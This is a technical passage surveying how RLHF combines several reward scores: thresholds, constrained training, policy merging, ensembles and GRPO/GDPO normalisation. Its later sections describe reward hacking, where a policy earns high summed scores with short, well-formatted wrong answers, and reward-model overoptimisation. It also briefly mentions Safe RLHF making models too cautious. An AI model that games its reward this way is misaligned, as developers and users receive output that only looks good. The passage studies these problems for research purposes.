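An outcome lies on the Pareto front if no available alternative improves one quality without loss in another. If the outcomes are single answers, A, B and C are all on the front, since moving from C to either of the others gains one quality and loses the other. On a plot with helpfulness on one axis and harmlessness on the other, maximising a weighted sum means sliding a straight line outwards, at an angle set by the weights, until it touches only the last point. That point can be A or B, but never C, because C lies just inside the line that joins them. If C scored 0.55 on both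 qualities, it would lie beyond that line, and any $w$ between 0.45 and 0.55 would select it.

When the set of possible scores is convex, meaning it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members, every point on the Pareto front maximises some weighted sum, although it may tie with others. Average scores form a convex set if a policy can mix answers in any proportion. But a weighted sum can miss any number of reasonable compromises among individual answers, whatever the weights, because the scores of individual answers don't form a convex set.

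In practice, the true Pareto front is unknown. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) defines it relative to the policies that a given training procedure can reach, because a better starting model or better data could raise every score at once.

The minimum, $R = \min_k r_k$, finds the compromises that a sum misses, but it is sensitive to shifts in a model's scores that would cancel in a sum. If the harmlessness model added 1 to all three answers above, the winner would switch from C to A. The minimum also depends mostly on the noisiest model. If an answer should score 0 on two qualities and one model's errors are ten times as large as the other's, the minimum will be close to the noisy model's score when that score is negative and close to 0 otherwise, so the accurate model hardly affects it. The problem grows with more models. If ten models each have independent errors with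 a standard deviation of 1, the lowest score of an answer that should score 0 on everything averages about −1.5.

### Llama 2's threshold

Meta trained two preference models for Llama 2, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and switched between their scores instead of adding them. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta used two because a single model can struggle to do well on both. Meta also mixed safety comparisons and public datasets into the helpfulness model's training data, and 10% of the safety model's data concerned helpfulness. That 10% was especially useful for comparing two safe answers.

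The table shows how often each model agreed with annotators on both kinds of test data. The last two rows cover only the pairs in which annotators called the preferred answer significantly better.

| Test data | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, all pairs | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Helpfulness, all pairs | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Safety, clearest pairs | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Helpfulness, clearest pairs | 64.6% | 80.7% |

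Each model does best on its own subject. The helpfulness model judges safety nearly as well as the safety model does, but the safety model is much worse than the helpfulness model at judging helpfulness. Meta suggests that the tension between the two goals may confuse a single model. The comparison can't confirm this because it doesn't include a model trained equally on both kinds of data.

To train the policy, Meta combined the two scores, both between 0 and 1, with this rule:

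$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{safe}}(x,y) & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag, or } r_{\text{safe}}(x,y) < 0.15 \\ r_{\text{help}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For Llama 2-Chat, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety and used one score or the other for each answer. It used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as one that might elicit unsafe answers, or if the safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. Below the threshold, therefore, a high helpfulness score cannot offset a low safety score. Meta then converted the selected score to log-odds and standardised it, partly to balance it with the KL penalty.

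This approach depends on how well a safety score threshold of 0.15 identifies unsafe answers. On Meta's safety test data, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. The tags cover part of this gap, since every answer to a tagged prompt gets the safety score. The 89% figure would probably be lower for ordinary prompts. About 44% of the answers in Meta's safety data were unsafe, and where unsafe answers are rarer, false alarms make up more of those flagged.

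The rule also compares scores from two different models. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while a harmless but useless answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets 0.05, so the unsafe answer ranks higher. A small error near the threshold can also decide the outcome, because if an answer has a helpfulness score of 0.9, raising its safety score from 0.14 to 0.16 raises its reward from 0.14 to 0.9. A threshold needs calibrated scores, and somebody has to set it again whenever the safety model changes.

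Human raters preferred the largest Llama 2 assistant to ChatGPT on 36% of helpfulness prompts and called 31.5% a tie. The two assistants differed in far more than the threshold rule, so we can't tell from this result whether a threshold works better than a weighted sum.

A year later, Meta's main recipe used one preference model "covering different capabilities" (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Meta trained it on all its preference data after removing pairs of similar answers. Meta then used the model to pick the best of 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and trained the policy to imitate the chosen answers. Picking the best answer uses only the order of the scores, so their scale no longer matters. Meta then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without scores from a preference model. DPO needed less compute and gave better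 results than the reinforcement learning methods Meta explored, especially at following instructions.

Meta still trained specialised versions of the policy for code and for languages other than English, which helped to collect data, and separate scoring models to filter out mathematics solutions with faulty steps. It also rated possible training examples with both the preference model and a Llama 3 model acting as a judge, and kept an example if *either* rating was high. The two ratings often differed, and this rule found the most good examples. It works like taking the maximum of the two ratings, the opposite of the cautious minimum. It suits a filter that shouldn't miss good examples, but it would be a poor rule for safety.

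Meta's move to one preference model is weak evidence that one model judges better, since Meta also changed the base model, the data and the training algorithm. It does show that a large developer was willing to drop specialised models after trying them.

### A limit on average harm

A developer can also maximise one quality subject to a limit on another. The method in *Safe RLHF*, from a team at Peking University, uses a helpfulness model and a cost model, whose score $c$ is higher for more harmful answers. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), and leaving out the KL penalty, the problem is

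$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_{\text{help}}(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le d$$

where the developer sets the limit $d$ in advance.

A limit on the cost needs a meaningful zero, which ordinary Bradley-Terry training doesn't supply. The team therefore had annotators compare pairs of answers and also label each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. The cost model's training treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer that lies on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. A positive cost then means that the model classifies the answer as harmful. The sign was right for 95.6% of test answers in the first round and for about 85% in the next two.

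Training maximises $r_{\text{help}} - \lambda c$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ adjusts itself. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also process images, gives the update as

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C$$

Here $J_C$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, and $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment. If $\lambda$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the average cost is 0.5 above the limit, $\lambda$ rises to about 1.05. If the cost is 0.5 below the limit, $\lambda$ falls to about 0.95. Training therefore puts more weight on avoiding harm while the cost is above the limit, and less once it is below.

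The policy is therefore always training on a weighted sum. If $\lambda$ converges, the ideal policy is the same as for a weight fixed at that value, so a limit on the average is another way of choosing the weight. It also lets harmless answers make up for harmful ones. In the painkiller example, suppose the limit requires an average harmlessness of at least 0.45. Without a KL penalty, the best policy gives A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time, for an average helpfulness of 0.55, and never gives C. A limit on each answer would exclude A and select C.

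The Peking University team began with a limit on every answer, but replaced it with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every possible answer is safe. Some later methods require more than a low average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which requires a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs.

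The team applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. On the test prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Human judges also rated the final model much more helpful. The team wrote new attack prompts before the second and third rounds, so the improvement can't be attributed to the limit alone.

They then compared the self-adjusting multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, using GPT-4 as the judge. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but worse than the self-adjusting multiplier. This is a little surprising, because in theory some fixed weight should lead to the same ideal policy. One explanation is that real training stops short of the ideal, so it helps to weight safety heavily early on and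 reduce that weight before over-optimisation sets in. Another is that the best fixed weight lay between the ones they tried.

They also collected single overall preferences for answers from the first round. Annotators agreed on 61.7% of these, compared with 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety when they judged the two separately. A policy trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with the limit. The experiment changed both the annotation and the training method, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

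The limit is the hard part to defend because it applies to an average cost rather than the share of answers that cause harm, which people could at least debate in familiar terms. The average also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose a policy has an average cost of 1 on hostile prompts and −3 on ordinary ones. If half the training prompts are hostile, the overall average is −1 and the policy meets a limit of 0. If 90% are hostile, the average is 0.6 and the same policy fails. Developers can also use limits to curb over-optimisation, but someone still has to choose them.

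### Merging policies after training

The methods above settle the trade-off before or during training. Rame and colleagues wanted developers to be able to choose it afterwards. They train one policy for each score, all from the same starting model, and then average the policies' parameters:

$$\theta = \sum_{i} \lambda_i\, \theta_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the full set of parameters of the policy trained on score $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is its share of the merged policy. With two scores, two training runs can produce a range of merged policies, whereas weighted-sum training needs a new run for every set of weights.

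Averaging the parameters of neural networks could easily produce a useless model. The method relies on the working hypotheses that a merged policy does at least as well on each score as the corresponding average of the separate policies' results, and that the merged policies trace out the Pareto front. Rame and colleagues prove that both hold approximately in a simplified setting where the parameters stay close together, which is more likely when the policies start from the same well-trained model. They note that parameters learned from scratch can't be averaged this way.

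They tested the method on a language model with 7 billion parameters. For summaries, one preference model focused on completeness and the other on factual accuracy. They measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news articles, merging scored 0.367 and weighted-sum training scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, merging scored 1.176 and weighted-sum training scored 1.186. The two methods were about equally good, and merging took less compute.

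Merging doesn't remove compensation, however. The guarantee that some merged policy will be best for a given user assumes that the user's preferences are a weighted sum of the scores, so it doesn't cover a user who judges a response by whichever of two qualities is worse.

The formula for the ideal policy suggests combining the policies' probabilities instead of their parameters. Let $\pi_k$ be the ideal policy for score $k$ alone, with the same starting model and the same $\beta$. If the weights add up to one, the ideal policy for the weighted sum is

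$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{w_k}$$

An answer scores well only if every policy gives it a reasonable probability. If the helpfulness policy gives a harmful answer a probability of 0.5 but the harmlessness policy gives it 0.0001, the product with equal weights (an exponent of 0.5 on each probability) is about 0.007. An answer that gets 0.2 from both has a product of 0.2.

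In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) approximate this rule by applying it to each token as the model writes. They also prove that averaging parameters cannot always produce the best policy for a weighted sum. On an assistant task with equal weights for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, their method scored 12.8% higher overall than merged parameters, though weighted-sum training balanced harmlessness and humour better. Preference models did all the scoring, so these results don't measure what people would prefer. The method also has to run every policy at once.

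*Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and Zou, 2026) shows that the combination can be exact for image generators when the training objectives are defined one step at a time. Each step draws from a normal distribution, and a weighted product of normal distributions is also normal. There is no equivalent shortcut for whole text answers.

Merged parameters tend to work badly when the scores conflict, because the separate policies then move far apart. In *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025) merge the policies every $m$ steps and restart each one from the merged policy. Merging after every step amounts to training on a weighted sum, and merging only at the end gives rewarded soups. Their analysis suggests that an intermediate $m$ may be best, but it assumes a convex loss, which neural networks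 don't have.

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, add and subtract parameters instead of averaging them. They use DPO to train a helpful policy and then, by swapping the preferred and rejected answers, an unhelpful one. The difference between their parameters is a preference vector for helpfulness. They do the same for harmlessness and add both vectors to the starting model:

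$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_1\big(\theta_{\text{helpful}} - \theta_{\text{unhelpful}}\big) + \eta_2\big(\theta_{\text{harmless}} - \theta_{\text{harmful}}\big)$$

A developer can change $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ in seconds, without retraining. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings of policies built from three base models, with $\eta_1 = \eta_2 = 1$. Each cell shows helpfulness, then harmlessness, and higher is better.

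| Base model | Rewarded soups | Safe RLHF | Preference vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 5.55 / 8.65 | 5.36 / 7.48 | 5.64 / 7.89 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 5.81 / 8.60 | 5.94 / 8.44 | 6.09 / 8.04 |
| Mistral, 7B | 4.90 / 8.70 | 3.40 / 8.47 | 4.97 / 7.36 |

Preference vectors always gave the most helpful policy, but rewarded soups always gave a more harmless one, so the two methods seem to strike different balances on the same trade-off. The Safe RLHF policy built on Mistral was far less helpful than the others, which fits Liang and colleagues' complaint that the method can make models too cautious. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the preference vector policy was both more helpful and more harmless than the Safe RLHF policy. The training algorithm may explain part of any difference, since the vectors came from DPO and the two rival methods used reinforcement learning.

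## How training exploits a combined score

Training also favours answers that score highly by mistake, whichever rule a developer uses to combine scores. It finds such mistakes even when they are too rare to affect a preference model's accuracy on a test set.

### How a search finds errors

Suppose one answer in 10,000 has a serious flaw that the preference model misses. The model gives these flawed answers a score of 6 and all the others a score of 0. A test set of 3,000 comparisons would probably contain one such answer or none, so the error would hardly affect the measured accuracy. By the formula for the ideal policy, training raises the share of flawed answers from 0.01% to about 4% with $\beta = 1$, and to 94% with $\beta = 0.5$.

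Ordinary noise does less damage, but it affects every score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat a score as the answer's true quality plus an independent error. If both are normally distributed and the error averages zero, answers that score $s$ points above the average are better than average by only

$$s \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}$$

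If the two variances are equal, half of any lead in score is error. Such a model would still rank 75% of random pairs correctly, a respectable accuracy.

In this simple case, a higher score always means a better answer on average, but the improvement is smaller than the score suggests. Quality can fall while the score rises only if the noise is not normally distributed and independent, for example if errors grow as the answers become less like the training data.

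### The rise and fall of quality

Gao and colleagues measured such a fall in models of the GPT-3 family. Human ratings were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a preference model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels and optimised policies against those smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising, but the larger model's score rose and then fell.

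The researchers optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was to generate $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-$n$). If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the stand-in's score $G$ closely followed

$$G_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad G_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, at a height of $a^2/4b$. Halving $b$ therefore doubles both the distance that a policy can safely move and the quality it can reach. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it went on to predict results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

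Larger preference models and more comparisons led to better policies. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the preference models did little better than guessing. A larger policy peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve quality at a given distance, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

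They also found weak evidence that preference models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of data. Better prediction therefore seems to help, but a developer can't tell from the loss when to stop optimising. These results are also from 2022, and they come from one model judging another, so they may not capture errors that people and preference models share, such as favouring confident answers.

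### Whether several models are harder to exploit

Averaging an ensemble reduces the error variance. In the example with equal variances, three models with independent errors would raise the genuine part of a lead from 50% to 75%. But models trained on the same comparisons tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the genuine part is 60% with three models and can't exceed 67% however many models are averaged.

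Specialised models don't get this benefit automatically. If two models score unrelated qualities, adding their scores increases the variance of the quality and of the error in the same proportion, so the genuine part stays at 50%. Adding the scores raises it only if the qualities overlap. For qualities as closely correlated as helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2, two models with independent errors would reach 66%, almost as much as an ensemble of two. Specialised models may also make smaller errors if narrow questions are easier to judge, but that improvement comes from dividing the task, not from adding the scores.

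In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared ensembles of three preference models with a single one, all based on a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used the scores for best-of-$n$ and for reinforcement learning, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting answers with those of a baseline. The ensembles beat the baseline consistently more often than the single model did. Three complete models needed too much memory for reinforcement learning, so the researchers had the ensemble members share one network, each with its own small set of extra parameters, and this worked well.

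They also tried a cautious score, the mean of the three scores minus a multiple of their standard deviation. This should penalise answers on which the models disagree, but it did about as well as the plain mean. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) had also proposed cautious scoring with an ensemble.

An ensemble can also grow over time. In iterated RLHF, developers collect new comparisons of the latest policy's answers, retrain the preference model and train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges. After each round they could use only the newest preference model, average the scores of all the models so far, take the lowest score, or average the models' parameters.

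With preference models of 70 million parameters, these methods performed similarly, and averaging the scores gave no significant gain over using the newest model alone. Training one model on the comparisons from all the rounds worked better than any of them. With 160 million parameters, the methods that used the average or the lowest score improved most, and by the fourth round they came close to the model trained on all the data. Perhaps very weak models make too many of the same errors for combining their scores to help.

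This result favours one model trained on all the data over several models trained on parts of it, but every model in the experiment judged the same overall preference. The older models in the ensemble were also at a disadvantage because they had not been trained on the newest policy's answers. An ensemble trained all at once, or a set of specialised models, need not have this problem.

New comparisons helped more than any method of combination. The first-round policy's quality collapsed once its KL divergence passed about 200, but policies from the fourth round did not collapse. The gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. Restarting the policy from the original language model in every round was the safest choice, because a policy that had badly over-optimised seldom recovered. These results come from a policy with only 410 million parameters.

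### A limit for each score

When a developer adds several scores together, each may stop being useful at a different point in training. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that stopping training early therefore doesn't solve the problem, because one score may already have stopped being useful while another still has room to improve. The best fixed weights also depend on how long training lasts.

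The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They judged quality by averaging several other automatic measures of wording and diversity. When they trained on either score alone, quality rose and then fell as the score increased. They call the score at which quality starts to fall its proxy point.

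The two proxy points depend on each other. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface that predicts quality from both scores together, and its highest point differed from the pair of proxy points found in separate experiments. A developer who finds a safe limit for each score separately can therefore get the combination wrong. The highest point is an estimate, however, because none of the training runs reached it.

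One of their methods keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model and requires each score to reach its proxy point $\theta_i$ and stay there:

$$\min_\pi \; D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_i] = \theta_i \;\text{ for every } i$$

Each score has a weight $\mu_i$ that changes during training by an amount proportional to $\theta_i - \mathbb{E}[r_i]$, the score's proxy point minus its average. The weight rises when the average is below the proxy point and falls when it is above. The weight can become negative, and training then pushes the score back down. Safe RLHF adjusts its weight in a similar way to limit harm, whereas here the limits apply to qualities that developers want.

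Moskovitz and colleagues report that such constraints improved quality. But to find the proxy points, they needed an independent measure of quality, which developers usually lack. Fitting the surface took several training runs, and it would take many more with ten scores. They also devised a search that uses less compute by adjusting the limits within a single run, but it still requires regular measurements of true quality.

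*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a single learned preference model, again using a second model to measure quality. Limiting the score can evidently help even when it isn't a combination of several scores.

### When the scores are right but the sum misleads

Training can also go wrong when each score measures what it should. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with three scores, each between 0 and 1 and each given a weight of 1. The scores measured whether the final answer was correct, whether the response had the required format, and whether it kept to a length limit.

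Between training steps 35 and 40, the average sum of the three scores rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while average accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, so the other two scores together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. The policy had learned to write short, tidy, wrong answers. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the developer wanted, even though each score was correct.

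The sum can rank these answers above better ones. A short, tidy, wrong answer scores 2 points, while a correct answer that is too long and badly formatted scores 1. A response that meets all three criteria would score 3, so the highest-scoring policy is still the one we want. Training gets stuck before it reaches that policy because format and brevity are much easier to learn than mathematics.

The training algorithm makes it harder to escape. Yuan and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, replaces the usual network for estimating future scores with a comparison among answers to the same prompt. For each prompt the policy generates a group of answers, and answer $j$ gets the training signal

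$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_j$ is the answer's combined score, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the scores in its group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage $A_j$ more likely and the others less likely.

If every prompt is equally hard, about 91% of groups of eight contain at least one correct answer when accuracy is 0.258, but only 53% do when it is 0.090. Groups with no correct answer give the policy no information about how to get the mathematics right.

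### Weights that respond to training

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), which recalculates the weights during training. It keeps running estimates of each score's mean $\mu_i$, standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and latest change $\Delta_i$, and computes

$$S_i = \operatorname{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big), \quad V_i = 1 + \lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i + \epsilon}, \quad P_i = \operatorname{softplus}(-k_p\,\Delta_i)$$

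where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the $K$ means, $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and $\operatorname{softplus}(z) = \ln(1+e^z)$ is a smooth function that is always positive. By default $k_s$ and $k_p$ are 5 and $\lambda$ is 1. $S_i$ is large for a score that lags behind the others, $V_i$ for one that varies a lot relative to its mean, and $P_i$ for one that has stalled or fallen. The new weights are

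$$w_i = K\,\frac{S_i V_i P_i}{\sum_j S_j V_j P_j}$$

This example uses the averages at step 40 and assumes that format and length are each at 0.94, every score is either 0 or 1, and no average is changing. $S_i$ is then 2.9 for accuracy and 0.22 for each of the others, and $V_i$ is about 4.2 for accuracy and 1.2 for each of the others. The weight for accuracy becomes about 2.87, and the other two weights become about 0.06 each. With these weights, a short, tidy, wrong answer earns 0.13 and a messy correct one earns 2.87.

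The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Each column shows scores averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, on a scale from 0 to 100. DRBO is an earlier method, shown here in a version that gives more weight to scores that have recently improved.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
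| Fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| DRBO | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

AMRP has the highest accuracy but the lowest mean of the three trained policies. Which policy is best depends on how much accuracy matters relative to format and length. If format and length have equal weight, AMRP beats fixed weights only when accuracy has more than about 51% of the total weight, and beats DRBO only above about 73%. Most people would probably weight accuracy that heavily for a mathematics problem, but a developer whose software can't read badly formatted answers might not.

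The mean of the three scores is the sum that training exploited, divided by three, so using it to choose a weighting method would favour the same shortcut. Accuracy alone isn't a fair test either, since the developers presumably added the other scores for a reason. To compare weighting methods, researchers need a measure of overall quality that they fix beforehand and keep out of training, such as people's choices between the finished policies' answers.

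Fixed weights are also a weak baseline here, because training with them made the model 18 points less accurate. Training with AMRP made it about 5 points more accurate. Much of the 23-point gap in the table depends on the use of GRPO, because with PPO, an older algorithm that does estimate future scores, fixed weights reached 54.34 and AMRP 57.79.

AMRP's gain over fixed weights was smallest with learned preference scores. When Yuan and colleagues trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, AMRP raised the average by about half a point. They attribute the small gain to the strong correlation between the three scores, which leaves little imbalance to correct. They also used ArmoRM for evaluation, so this test couldn't detect over-optimisation of ArmoRM itself.

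Raising the weight of a lagging score is also risky because the score may lag due to an unreliable preference model, rather than because the quality is hard to achieve. $V_i$ increases this risk, since noise raises the standard deviation. AMRP can therefore give a noisy score more weight, whereas fitting weights to people's choices would give it less. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't check whether the scores are valid.

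AMRP also weakens the connection between the weights and the developer's priorities. A developer can multiply each $S_i V_i P_i$ by a fixed priority, but when the researchers gave accuracy twice the priority of each of the others, average accuracy was 60.19, slightly lower than with equal priorities. The weights seem to depend much more on how training is going than on the priorities the developer sets.

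### Normalising before or after adding

GRPO can also lose information when it normalises the sum. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers to a prompt and two scores that are each 0 or 1. In one case, the first answer fails on both scores and the second succeeds on one, so the sums are 0 and 1. In the other, the first answer still fails on both but the second succeeds on both, so the sums are 0 and 2. GRPO normalises both pairs of sums to the same values, so the second answer gets no extra credit for succeeding on both scores.

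| Sums | Mean | Standard deviation | Signal after normalising the sum | Signal after normalising each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 1.41 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it encourages an answer that succeeds on both scores no more strongly than one that succeeds on only one. GDPO normalises each score within the group and then adds the results. An answer that succeeds on both scores gets 0.71 from each, while a score on which the two answers tie contributes nothing. GDPO then normalises across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps the signals at a stable size while preserving the stronger signal for succeeding on both scores.

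GDPO doesn't preserve every distinction. Liu and colleagues also describe three answers that score 1, 1 and 0 on one criterion and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every sum is 1, so GRPO gives no signal. With equal weights, GDPO gives none either, because each answer's two normalised scores are opposites and cancel, although Liu and colleagues say that it would give one. The developer has to weight the criteria differently to get a signal.

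Dividing by the spread is a choice of weights, as standardisation before fitting is, but here the weights change from prompt to prompt. In a group of eight answers, the gap between success and failure on a 0-or-1 score becomes 2.8 points if one answer succeeds and 1.9 if four do. GDPO therefore gives extra weight to rare successes. That may be why it reached an average accuracy of 52.54 in Yuan and colleagues' tests with fixed weights, compared with 37.53 for GRPO. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, uses GDPO because high-variance scores could otherwise dominate the sum.

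Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The next table shows how a 7-billion-parameter model did on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, after training with one score for correctness and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. In the last two rows, an answer earned the length score only if it was correct.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
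| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO did better than GRPO, but with a plain sum both left the model less accurate than before training. Rewarding short answers only when they were correct improved accuracy as much as changing the algorithm did. This condition removes the reward for being short and wrong, which no positive weight on length can do. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by at most 1.3 points, and the share clearly rose only at 0.25. When one score is much easier to earn than another, the weights are a poor guide to what the policy will learn.

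### Scores that have stopped being informative

Like standardisation, GDPO magnifies the noise in a score that hardly varies. Any score can come to vary this little during training, once nearly all the answers do well on it. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which fluctuations of 0.05 in one score become signals of about 1.4, nearly as large as the 1.7 from a real improvement on the other score. These magnified fluctuations reverse the order of two answers.

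SAW weights each score in proportion to its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. A score with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has a coefficient of about 0.05, and one with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4 has a coefficient of 2. Their weights are therefore about 0.03 and 0.97.

He and colleagues tested SAW on models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, trained to call software tools correctly and in the right format. Adding SAW to GRPO raised overall accuracy by 1.0 point on the smaller model and 0.1 on the larger. Adding it to GDPO raised accuracy by 0.2 and 1.0 points, respectively. Gains this small could easily be due to chance. Without SAW, GDPO was slightly less accurate than GRPO on the larger model, although Liu and colleagues had found the opposite on an earlier version of the same benchmark.

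The formula suits scores from rules better than scores from preference models. The coefficient of variation depends on where zero lies, which is arbitrary for a Bradley-Terry score. Adding 10 to every helpfulness score, for example, would sharply reduce the weight on helpfulness. He and colleagues suggest measuring these scores from the lowest one in the batch, but then a single unusually bad answer can change the weights for every other answer in the batch.

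## People who disagree about what is good

The methods so far combine qualities, such as accuracy and brevity, into one verdict on an answer. Developers also have to combine the verdicts of different people, who may reach opposite ones on the same answer. A weighted sum can be used for both. One person's choices show how she wants to trade accuracy against brevity, but when one person wants blunt medical advice and another wants it gentle, no fact about either of them settles whose wish should count for more.

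Splitting a preference model into separate models for each quality doesn't remove the problem of disagreement between people. A harmlessness model learns from many people who disagree about harm, so it has to combine their views just as a general model does. Fitting the weights also combines people's views. If half the judges care twice as much about helpfulness as about harmlessness and the other half have the opposite priorities, the fitted weights come out about equal, which doesn't match any judge's priorities.

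The result can also depend on whether judgements are combined across people first or across qualities first. Suppose three judges accept an answer only if it is both helpful and harmless. The first finds it both, the second finds it helpful but harmful, and the third finds it harmless but unhelpful. Two judges call it helpful and two call it harmless, so specialised models trained on these verdicts would rate it well on both qualities. But two judges reject it, so a general model trained on their overall verdicts would rate it badly. Social choice theorists, who study how to turn individual preferences into group decisions, call this the discursive dilemma.

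### Pooled training as an election

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses what a preference model learns when its input omits something that affects the judges' choices, such as who the judge is or which question the judge was answering. It proves that Bradley-Terry training on the pooled choices ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives.

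Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the loss is at its minimum, every answer $y$ satisfies

$$\sum_z \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_z P(y \succ z)$$

where $z$ runs over all the answers and $y$ gets half a win against itself. The right-hand side is $y$'s Borda score. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(y)$ for every answer, so a higher Borda score always means a higher $r(y)$.

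Suppose 51 people rank answer A over B over C, and 49 rank B over C over A. The table shows the share of people who prefer each answer to each of the others.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| B | 0.49 | – | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.00 | – | 0.49 |

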